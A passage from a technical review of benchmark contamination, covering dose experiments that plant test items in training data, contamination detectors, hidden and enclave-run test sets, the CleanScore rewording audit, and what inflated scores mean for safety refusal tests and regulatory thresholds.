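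- *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations on public and private questions that combine several kinds of reasoning. The two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions.
- *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a hidden test set of 500 questions, a public validation set, and 672 reserve questions to replace the hidden set if it leaks.

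*NitiBench+* states that a model whose public score is far ahead of its hidden score has seen the public questions. *MCP-Atlas* treats such a gap only as a reason to investigate, which is sensible because chance alone can produce one. With 500 tasks in each half, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points for a model that completes 60% of them. An easier public half would also raise every model's public score, so differences in the gap between models are more informative than the average gap. The close agreement in *GIM* may mainly show that its two parts are equally hard, since many of the models were probably finished before the test came out. In that case, the agreement would be a useful baseline for later models.

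Detecting exposure from a model's outputs is a poor substitute for a matched set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several detectors on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on one part of some mathematics benchmarks but not another. None of the detectors could reliably tell the two parts apart.

Some researchers alter existing safety prompts automatically instead of keeping new ones secret. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) changed the text and images in tests for models that accept both, by replacing words, adding typing errors, mixing languages and generating new pictures. One model's safety score fell by nearly 10 points. But these changes deliberately make the test harder, and some imitate known jailbreaks, so the drop does not measure optimism alone. Paraphrase audits such as CleanScore make milder changes.

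### Keeping hidden prompts hidden

A hidden prompt is exposed the first time someone sends it to a company's model, because the text passes through the company's computers. The model under test has already been trained, so its score is not affected, but the prompt could end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and promises not to store prompts. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial models, and held back a few problems in case of a leak.

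In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a technical alternative from Google. The model and the prompts are loaded into a secure enclave, a computing environment with hardware-encrypted memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, which both sides check. Each side then uploads its material and approves the code, and the enclave runs the test and releases the results. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed.

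Their report gives no scores, so it demonstrates the procedure but gives no evidence of how safe the model is. The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect some of its code, which was proprietary, and Google's own services verified the enclave's signature.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge a test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works. AILuminate comes fairly close to this, although MLCommons also keeps the details of its graders secret. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training narrowly on the published list of hazards, which MLCommons forbids. Angulo and colleagues count a private test set as a remedy for only one of their five types of contamination.

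### Later patients and later prompts

Medical researchers often use *temporal validation*, which tests a risk score on patients who arrived after those used to build it. The later patients cannot have influenced the model, but treatments, record-keeping and the kinds of patients admitted may have changed since. A drop in performance therefore combines optimism with the effects of those changes.

When safety prompts are regularly renewed, a model cannot have trained on the ones written after it was finished, but those prompts may reflect new kinds of attack. A retro-holdout tries to remove the effect of time by imitating the old questions, so it is better for measuring how much exposure to the test data inflates a score. A temporal test, which uses newer questions, is better for predicting how a model will handle the requests it receives next.

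Renewed sets could also solve the problem of weak reference models. Suppose an evaluator publishes one batch of harmful prompts in January and another in July. A model finished in December, before either batch, cannot have seen them. A model finished in May may have trained on the January batch only. The refusal rates might be:

| Model | January batch | July batch | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
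| Finished in December | 88% | 85% | 3 |
| Finished in May | 96% | 89% | 7 |

The December model's results suggest that the July prompts are 3 points harder. Subtracting those 3 points from the May model's 7-point gap leaves an estimated 4 points of optimism on the January batch. The December model is only five months older than the May model, so the two should be much closer in ability than GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-4 were.

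The subtraction assumes that harder prompts raise both models' failure rates by the same number of points. They may instead raise every model's rate by the same proportion. The December model's failure rate rose by a quarter, from 12% to 15%, so the May model's 11% in July would correspond to 8.8% in January without exposure. It failed on 4% in January, so the optimism would be 4.8 points. An evaluator could check which assumption fits better by testing several unexposed models of different abilities, if their developers keep them available.

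## Models trained on known doses of test items

Comparing old and new questions works only if the two sets are equally hard, which no similarity test can prove. Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which test items go into the training data and how many times each appears. Because the choice is random, the seen and unseen items are equally hard on average. The difference between the model's scores on the two groups is the optimism caused by exposure at that *dose*, meaning the number of copies of each item in the training data. Researchers also plant items this way to check audits such as CleanScore.

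Another design trains two models, one with the test items and one without, and compares their scores on those items. This requires an extra training run. If training on some items makes a model better at the whole task, the difference in scores includes that real improvement as well as the optimism.

### Dose and model size

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven tests of knowledge and common sense. They filtered out near-duplicates, because all seven tests contained questions that repeated other questions or gave away their answers. They then kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted the rest into web text, word for word, between 4 and 144 times each.

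They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. This ratio comes from research on a model called Chinchilla and makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The accuracies were:

| Parameters | Left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
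| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest, even though the largest trained on 13 times as much other text. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added between 5 and 20 points. At 144 copies the smallest model gained the most, but only because every model scored close to 100% and the larger ones had started higher. In preliminary tests, a single copy often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

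Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with test items inserted up to 256 times. With 100 billion tokens of training text, a single copy of the items raised accuracy on three of the tests. Increasing the text to 500 billion tokens weakened memorisation on nearly every task. On items left out of training, the exposed models did slightly better in one test and in some versions of another, but worse in a third, so almost all of the gain came from having seen the inserted items.

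### One copy of the MATH test

Those tests are mostly multiple-choice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and dose, from 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test.

Training on up to ten copies of the test problems made little difference to how many the models solved. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near their maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none, at any dose tested. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

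These doses are very high. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text. One copy would be about 0.00001% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' *loss* on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They fitted the formula

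loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *E* is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. For models that had not seen the test, the estimated floor was 3.594, which corresponds to giving each correct token a typical probability of about 2.7%. Almost every model trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. By this measure, one copy was worth more than unlimited training on clean text.

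This result is extrapolated from five small models with one training run each, so the real floor could be lower. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean a higher score. The models that had seen one copy still solved almost no problems, so their scores on a test that counts correct answers would have been barely inflated.

Models also reproduced long memorised answers less reliably when their output was more random. Language models choose each token with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly exposed ones. For the largest model at 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A refusal can be a single sentence, so raising the temperature may reduce inflated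 scores much less in safety tests.

### How exposure fades

Bordt and colleagues also exposed a small model to test items early in training, then continued with fresh text only. After 20 tokens per parameter of fresh text, every dose still raised the scores. After 100 tokens per parameter, even 144 copies no longer raised them. The new text had to be varied for the model to forget completely. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the forgetting stopped partway.

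The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of each of four tests partway through its training raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly with each update. Over many updates, the direct contribution of early training data shrinks towards zero. Bordt and colleagues use this to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate is indirect, and they had to assume the strength of the weight decay Meta used.

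Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that training on extra fresh text weakened the effect of exposure to test items. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for models with little or no exposure and raised it for heavily exposed ones.

Forgetting is less complete when copies keep appearing during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 140 tokens per parameter and spreading the copies throughout training. Four copies added about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19. Popular test questions are likely to be scattered similarly through a model's training data because they appear on many web pages.

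*Hubble* also varied when the test items and other planted texts appeared in training. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, and it memorised texts that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread throughout.

*The Contamination Paradox* attributes the effects of dose and model size to a model's capacity and its incentive to memorise. A model with more parameters has more room for test items. The incentive is how much memorising the items would reduce the overall training loss, and it falls as they become a smaller share of the data. These two factors alone do not explain why the same number of copies has more effect late in training than early.

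### Exposure during fine-tuning

Developers do most safety training near the end, when little further training remains to make the model forget test items it has seen. The closest evidence on the effect of seeing test items this late comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step, using worked answers from a stronger model. A version trained only on clean examples averaged 38.4% over six mathematics and science tests, while a version also trained on questions from those tests averaged 47.2%.

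They also fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions. The average score of one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, while the score of a similar model based on Qwen rose only from 54.4% to 57.1%. Some of these gains may come from real learning, since the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

Further training did not remove the effect. Both the clean and exposed versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on clean questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Afterwards, the clean version scored 40.5% and the exposed version 45.5%, so about 5 points of the difference remained. Wang and colleagues report a remaining difference of 7.1 points, but they compare the exposed model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before it.

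### Why there is no standard discount

In these experiments, four copies of a test raised OLMo-7B's score by 17 points immediately after exposure, but by only about 2 points after some further training. In the smaller model, where the copies were spread throughout a long training run, they added about 1 point. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as five points, whenever a test was public would be wrong in all three cases.

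Correcting a score with the mixture formula requires both the share of the test that the model has seen and the difference between its scores on seen and unseen items. That difference depends on the dose, the timing and the size of the model. Today's leading models are far larger than the models in these experiments, which should increase memorisation, but they also train on far more text, which should reduce it. This makes the score difference hard to extrapolate to them.

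### Can outsiders detect exposure?

An outside evaluator who cannot measure optimism may also be unable to tell reliably whether the model has seen the test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* checked three detection methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the training data were known, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

Each method failed for a different reason:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* looks for signs that a model finds the suspect items more familiar than comparable items it has not seen. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched, but otherwise it could mistake a difference in style or difficulty for exposure.
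- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses another language model to write the comparison items. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, that model wrote such poor imitations that a simple classifier could tell them from real ones without consulting the model under audit.
- *CoDeC* measures how often showing a model one item from a test makes it less confident about another. It gave similar results for the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

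The 60% figure may even overstate how well the methods work. In the OLMo 2 part of the study, the model had trained on only one of the six question sets. A detector that always answered "not seen" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, but the three methods were right in 12, 13 and 9.

A negative result may simply mean that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items an audit needs. Let α be the share of items the model has seen, and let *e* be the gap between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting exposure, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about

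(2.49 ÷ (α × *e*))² items.

Suppose *e* is 0.5, meaning the detector ranks a seen item above an unseen one about 64% of the time if its scores follow bell curves. With 400 prompts, the detector could reliably detect exposure only if the model had seen at least a quarter of them. With 100 prompts, the size of JailbreakBench's harmful set, the model would need to have seen at least half. These figures are rough, because the formula failed in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues tested it directly on small audits. They recommend simulating the planned audit rather than relying on the formula.

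Low doses are the hardest to detect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested standard detectors on the larger Hubble models. Their AUC was 0.52 to 0.56 for items with one copy in the training data, barely better than guessing, and nearly 1 for items with 64 or more copies. Missing low doses matters because the fine-tuning experiments show that exposure that is hard to detect can have more than a small effect on scores.

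Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on clean questions made earlier exposure to test questions harder to detect but left much of the score inflation in place. A detector based on loss had an AUC of 0.75 before this training and 0.61 after it. They traced the drop to clipping, a common rule that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC fell by only 0.02. When test questions were part of the last stage of training, most detectors did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning is routine, so a developer could hide the evidence unintentionally.

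A model's activations may not reveal whether it has seen test items. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, searched for traces of exposure in the activations of several models, including some that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The method detected no exposure in any of the models, even those known to have it. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction. Braun argues that the only exact comparison is between items assigned at random before training.

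### What developers could do by drawing lots

Only the developer can make that random assignment. Wei and colleagues propose *spiking*, in which a developer deliberately adds some test items to the training data at known doses. These items show how strongly a detector responds to items the model has seen. The developer can then estimate the probability that the model has seen any other item and correct its score:

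corrected score = *q* × (predicted score without exposure) + (1 − *q*) × (actual score),

where *q* is the estimated probability of exposure. The prediction comes from a separate language model, adjusted using items that the first model has not seen. For example, if a model refuses a prompt, *q* is 0.8 and the predicted chance of refusal without exposure is 0.9, the corrected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.

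They tried this on simulated tests of 500 multiple-choice questions, 30% of which were in the training data. Because each Hubble model has a clean twin, they could check the corrected scores against the right answer. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Questions in the training data | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
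| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when the exposed items are a random sample and the dose is substantial. When the exposed items are mostly easy, it turns an almost correct score into one that is off by 11 points, and when they are mostly hard, it removes only about half of the error. At the lowest dose, the method of Singh and colleagues, which requires no planted items, had an error of 7.4 points, which was worse than no correction.

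Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the detector, but predicting unexposed scores took several hundred. A detector calibrated on Wikipedia passages also worked reasonably well on other tests. All the spiked items were exact copies, so these results do not show how well the method handles paraphrases.

### The missing experiment on refusals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained models on known doses of refusal prompts and measured the effect on refusal rates.

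Some training data overlaps with safety tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning dataset UltraFeedback overlaps with TruthfulQA, and that WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, overlaps with safety evaluations. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that 196 of 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails safety test were also in its safety training data, 185 of them word for word. Excluding those prompts from the main results was sensible, but comparing refusal rates on the overlapping and remaining prompts would have given at least a rough estimate of how much the overlap inflated the scores.

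Training on test items might affect refusals differently from mathematical solutions. A model that learns to refuse one request for a weapon may well refuse others, which would make the optimism smaller. But safety training comes late and the answers are short, and both would help the model retain a memorised refusal. Copies of the test on the web may have little effect, because lists of harmful prompts often come without the refusals a developer wants the model to learn.

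A developer could measure how much exposure to test prompts raises a safety score during a normal training run. Suppose it writes 2,000 harmful prompts and randomly assigns half of them to the safety training data, keeping close variants in the same half. The finished model refuses 99% of the included prompts and 90% of the others, a difference of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2. The developer could then use this difference in the mixture formula for a similar public test, provided the model had seen the public prompts at the same dose and stage of training.

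Random assignment needs only one training run, instead of the hundreds of refits that the clinical bootstrap uses to estimate optimism. Random assignment should also do little harm to the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 1.8% of their model's training data for ten experiments at once, and its accuracy on left-out questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary version. The developers of Apertus, an open language model, have already planted texts to study what it memorises.

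To publish a credible difference, a developer would have to keep the left-out prompts away from everyone who writes safety data or chooses between versions of the model. It would also have to include some prompts in training once and others many times, because testing a single dose would give little information about the effects of other doses. It would have to repeat the experiment for each new model, since a change in size or training schedule could change the difference.

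## CleanScore: auditing a model whose training data are unknown

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) presents an audit for evaluators who see only a model's outputs, not its training data. The audit compares the model's performance on a public test with its performance on reworded versions of the same questions. It gives an interval for how much better the model does on the published wording, but does not determine whether the model is contaminated.

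### The advantage of the public wording

Each public question gets two rewrites, which stay private until the models have answered everything. A rewrite of an arithmetic problem changes the names, objects and sentence structure but keeps every number, the reasoning and the answer. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap for question *i* is

*D*ᵢ = score on the public wording − average score on the two rewrites.

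A model that solves a question's public version and one of its two rewrites has a gap of 0.5 on that question. The estimator, written Δ, is the average gap over the sampled questions. If a model gets 150 of 200 public versions right (75%) and 288 of 400 rewrites right (72%), Δ is 3 percentage points.

Rewrites match the originals much more closely than newly written problems like those in GSM1k do. But the audit can only detect an advantage that depends on the wording.

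### Exposure or awkward rewrites

A positive gap may have nothing to do with exposure, because a rewrite can simply be harder to follow than the original. Opoku and Banahene therefore split the gap into two parts:

Δ = τ + *b*.

Here τ is the part of the gap due to exposure, and *b* is the *form mismatch*, the gap the same model would have shown if it had never seen the test. The audit measures only their sum.

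CleanScore estimates *b* using control questions that have never been public, 60 in arithmetic and 40 in science. Each question has a first version, which stands in for the public wording, and two rewrites made under the usual rules. No model can have trained on any version, so the average gap on these questions, *b*꜀, comes only from form mismatch and chance.

This is a negative control, like the old models that Haimes and colleagues used to check their new TruthfulQA questions. Epidemiologists use negative controls too. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* compares three flu vaccines in 4.3 million people, including how often each group had cataracts, haemorrhoids and appendicitis. Flu vaccines should not affect those conditions, so a difference would suggest that the groups differed in something other than their vaccine.

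*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that a control intended to detect bias must meet. The exposure under study must not affect it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the main comparison. The private questions meet the first condition because nobody had published them.

The second condition is less certain. A language model drafted the control questions and all the rewrites, so the control gap compares two machine-written texts, while the gap on the public test compares human-written text with a machine's rewrite. If models do better on human writing, the control questions will not reveal it. *Negative controls* (2023) adds that a control result near zero can also come from two biases that cancel out.

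### The sensitivity interval

Opoku and Banahene deal with this uncertainty by assuming that the two mismatches differ by no more than a stated amount ρ, the *transport radius*:

|*b* − *b*꜀| ≤ ρ.

An auditor cannot determine ρ from the data, so they have to choose it by judgement and should report the results for several values. Opoku and Banahene fixed five values in advance, ranging from 0 to 10 points, with 2 points as the main one.

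If the interval for Δ runs from *L* to *U*, and the interval for *b*꜀ runs from *L*꜀ to *U*꜀, then the exposure effect τ lies between

*L* − *U*꜀ − ρ and *U* − *L*꜀ + ρ.

Suppose the gap interval is −2 to +5 points, the control interval is −3 to +3, and the radius is 2. The interval for the exposure effect then runs from −2 − 3 − 2 = −7 to 5 + 3 + 2 = +10, so it is 17 points wide, while the gap interval is 7 points wide. For 95% confidence, each of the two starting intervals needs 97.5% confidence, since either could miss its true value.

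If the public and control questions are independent samples and both are large enough, the auditor can combine their variances instead of adding the half-widths. In the example, the interval would shrink to about −4.5 to +7.5. The radius would still add 2 points at each end, however many questions the auditor used.

The interval is misleading if the radius is too small. In a simulation with 800 questions of each kind and a true difference in mismatch of 5 points, intervals built with a radius of zero contained the real exposure effect only 45% of the time. A radius of 2.5 points raised this to 93%, and a radius of 5 points raised it to nearly 100%.

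The gap interval itself can also be very wide. The safest version makes no assumption about how the gaps are distributed, only that each lies between −1 and 1. For *n* questions and 95% confidence, its half-width is

√(2 × ln 40 ÷ *n*).

With 200 questions this is 19 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 2,950 questions, more than twice the size of the GSM8k test set.

The usual interval, based on how much the observed gaps vary, is much narrower because most gaps are exactly zero, but it is unreliable when very few questions have a nonzero gap. Opoku and Banahene therefore use the wide interval whenever an audit has fewer than 200 questions or fewer than 30 nonzero gaps.

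### Five open models and a null result

They audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8k and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The estimated advantages of the public wording, in percentage points, were:

| Model | GSM8k | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.5 ± 4.5 | +1.8 ± 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +4.5 ± 5.8 | +1.5 ± 19.2 |
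| Phi-3-mini | +1.8 ± 3.5 | −0.3 ± 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 ± 5.5 | −0.8 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 ± 4.7 | +3.3 ± 3.6 |

All ten intervals include zero. The two wide intervals come from the rule about nonzero gaps. Four intervals have an upper end of about 5 points or less, which rules out a large advantage from the exact wording.

The first run's 320-token limit on arithmetic answers was too low and cut off 41% of the smaller Qwen model's answers. When Opoku and Banahene allowed 768 tokens, the larger Qwen model's score on the public wording rose from 71% to 93%. The estimated advantages stayed small, and all the new intervals included zero.

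Separating exposure from form mismatch is much harder with so few control questions. The narrowest of the ten intervals for the exposure effect, for Phi-3-mini on GSM8k, runs from roughly −11 to +13 points. Opoku and Banahene would report an advantage only if both the gap interval and the exposure interval excluded zero. In simulations with a ten-point advantage, this rule detected it in only 5% of GSM8k audits and 11% of ARC audits, while the gap interval alone detected it at least 95% of the time.

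A larger audit would detect an advantage more reliably. Opoku and Banahene have registered a plan for one with 800 public and 900 control questions. In simulations, an audit of this size detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time for every model. They have not yet run it.

They also compared the models' confidence in their answers to the two kinds of wording. Phi-3-mini was more confident on the public ARC wording (p = 0.017), but its accuracy was almost the same on both. This was the only such result in ten tests, so it could easily be chance. Even if the difference were real, familiarity that didn't change any answers wouldn't require correcting the score.

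### What rewording cannot detect

A model that has learned a question's content will keep its advantage on the rewrites, as with the paraphrased guard tests. To measure how much of the effect this hides, Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked test questions to four small models.

For each model, they added 100 of the 200 GSM8k questions, chosen at random and in their public wording, to a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples. They trained on this set for three passes and repeated the training with four random seeds. The other 100 questions served as a control, because fine-tuning can change a model's ability in general. The gains on leaked questions relative to that control, in percentage points, were:

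| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen rewrites | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, the leak raised scores by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two would find only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). For StableLM, the difference has the wrong sign, so the audit would find no evidence of the leak, even though the leak raised the model's score on those questions by 18 points.

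If *s* is the invisible share, then

total effect = visible gap ÷ (1 − *s*).

A visible advantage of 2 points could therefore mean a total of 4 points if *s* is 50%, or about 8 points if it is 76%. The interval for *s* includes 100%, and the total grows without limit as *s* approaches that value. The same calculation weakens the null results. The upper end for Phi-3-mini on GSM8k is about 5 points, which could mean a total of 11 points, 22 points or more, even if form mismatch is zero.

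These figures, like those from the dose experiments, depend on the models and the training, so they should not be used as a standard multiplier. The gains for OLMo-2-1B partly reflect protection from the damage done by fine-tuning, which lowered its accuracy on the untouched questions by 34 points in its first run. In the MATH experiments, by contrast, nearly all of the effect would have been visible, because those models were trained from scratch and failed on reworded problems. A model that can already do some arithmetic may learn more than the wording from a leaked solution.

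The format of the leaked text also affects accuracy. Opoku and Banahene first leaked ARC questions to StableLM with a line giving the letter of the right option. Accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points, because they scored the model by the probability it assigned to each option's text, not by the letter it chose. When they leaked each question with the text of the right answer instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to the control on the public wording and by 51 on the rewrites.

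The audit gap was therefore −2 points, despite a large leak. The ARC rewrites change the question but keep the answer options, so a memorised answer works equally well on the original and rewritten questions. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, the leak still raised accuracy by about 20 points. The same fine-tuning without leaked questions changed none of these measures by more than 2 points.

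A developer who trains on paraphrases of a test, deliberately or not, could also pass this audit. In an earlier experiment with two even smaller models, training on the public wording raised the audit gap by 2 points in one and 4 points in the other, though the second estimate is uncertain. Training on rewrites of the same questions did not raise it in either model.

### Other models as the reference

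New questions can reveal the part of the effect that carries over to rewrites, but they may differ in difficulty from the public ones. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this with a set of reference models. It tests these models on both the public questions and a comparison set, which can contain rewordings, new questions of the same kind or a different test of the same skill. It then ranks the scores on each set, matches scores of equal rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the comparison set into the expected score on the public test.

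In CleanScore's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set. The curve gives 37% as the expected score on the public test, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. CleanScore calculates the uncertainty by resampling both the questions and the reference models, because a different choice of models would give a different curve.

This worked well on models deliberately trained on half of each test. Across these models, the estimates from new questions explained 94% of the variation in the real differences between the seen and unseen halves. On GSM8k, among the models whose exposure was detectable with rewordings, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with rewordings. Rewording therefore missed roughly 56% of the effect, within the range that Opoku and Banahene found. The true figure is probably higher, because this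 average leaves out the models for which rewording detected nothing.

The 20 reference models, from developers such as Meta, Microsoft and Google, showed a similar pattern. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested each against the others, they found no significant inflation using reworded questions, but new questions turned up four cases of between 3 and 8 points, including 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8k.

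Reference models remove only differences in difficulty that affect every model in the same way. Phi-2's score on GSM8k appeared to be inflated by 36 points when the comparison was MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that a difference in format explains this, because GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning and their multiple-choice version of MathQA did not. Refusal tests could have the same problem if developers disagree about what a model should refuse.

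The method also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If exposure has raised all their scores by 5 points, a model whose score is inflated by the same amount will appear clean. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models and judging new methods, which they consider the most important uses of a benchmark.

### Stable rankings and safety thresholds

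In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examine whether exposure changes the order of models. They reanalysed the *ConStat* data, which include 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned under known conditions. They took each model's score on the original questions minus its score on rewordings, then subtracted the same gap for an unexposed base model.

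The corrected effect averaged +0.187, or 18.7 percentage points, for models trained on the test questions. It was −0.012 for the negative control, two models trained only on the legitimate training questions. The correction is essential because rewording made the HellaSwag questions harder. Even clean base models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions, so without a control, an auditor would have concluded that every model was contaminated.

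Exposure had almost no effect on the ranking of the 47 public models. The correlation between the rankings on original and reworded questions was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method did detect a large change on GSM8k, where a model that Xiao and Cheng knew to be heavily exposed fell 17 places when they switched to reworded questions.

The planted leaks in *CleanScore* make the 0.997 correlation less reassuring, because much of the effect of exposure may remain in the scores on reworded questions. Newly generated questions are a better comparison, and with those the correlation was still 0.972 overall, although it was 0.862 on HellaSwag. Xiao and Cheng attribute the lower overall figure to noise added by using different questions. Rankings seem fairly stable, at least for these tests of ability.

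Even if exposure leaves the ranking of models unchanged, it can affect which models meet a safety threshold. Suppose three models would give acceptable answers to 86%, 88% and 92% of test prompts without exposure, and that exposure adds 4 points to each score. The new scores of 90%, 92% and 96% correlate perfectly with the originals, but all three models now meet a 90% threshold that only the third should have met. Xiao and Cheng say that their method cannot detect exposure that affects all models equally.

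Regulators already use such thresholds. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by China's market regulator and its standards agency, requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks. It also suggests using a bank of safety test questions to improve the model, then testing it again. If a provider used the same questions to improve the model, retest it and run the 90% check, the result would be apparent performance.

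AILuminate uses both absolute and relative standards. Ghosh and colleagues set an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe responses for its top grade. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system, so they would not change if exposure lowered both systems' failure rates by the same proportion. The top grade could change, however. If exposure hid 27% of failures, as in the earlier example of 400 harmful prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.13% would score 0.095% and pass. MLCommons reduces this risk by grading on hidden prompts.

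### Rewording a harmful request

CleanScore could work for a safety test with an answer key, such as multiple-choice TruthfulQA, as long as the rewrites changed the answer options too. A refusal test has no answer key to preserve. A script can check that a rewritten arithmetic problem keeps its numbers and its answer, but the right response to a rewritten harmful request depends on whether it is still harmful.

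In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each of 370 public harmful prompts. These were a paraphrase made by translating the prompt into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of Chinese and the original language, and an indirect question. Claude, the judge, rated the harmful intent as preserved in 92% of the paraphrases but only 82% of the indirect questions.

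Even a few rewrites that lose the original harmful intent can produce a misleading gap. Suppose a model that has never seen the test data refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If 8% of the rewrites have become harmless, it will refuse 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 10% = 88.2% of them. The model then appears to do almost 7 points better on the public wording, although it has handled the harmless rewrites correctly.

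The original prompts come from HarmBench and AdvBench, which had been public for some time. Comparing them with the paraphrases therefore comes close to a CleanScore audit of refusals, without the control questions:

| Model | Refused, original | Refused, paraphrase | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 87.6% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 88.4% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
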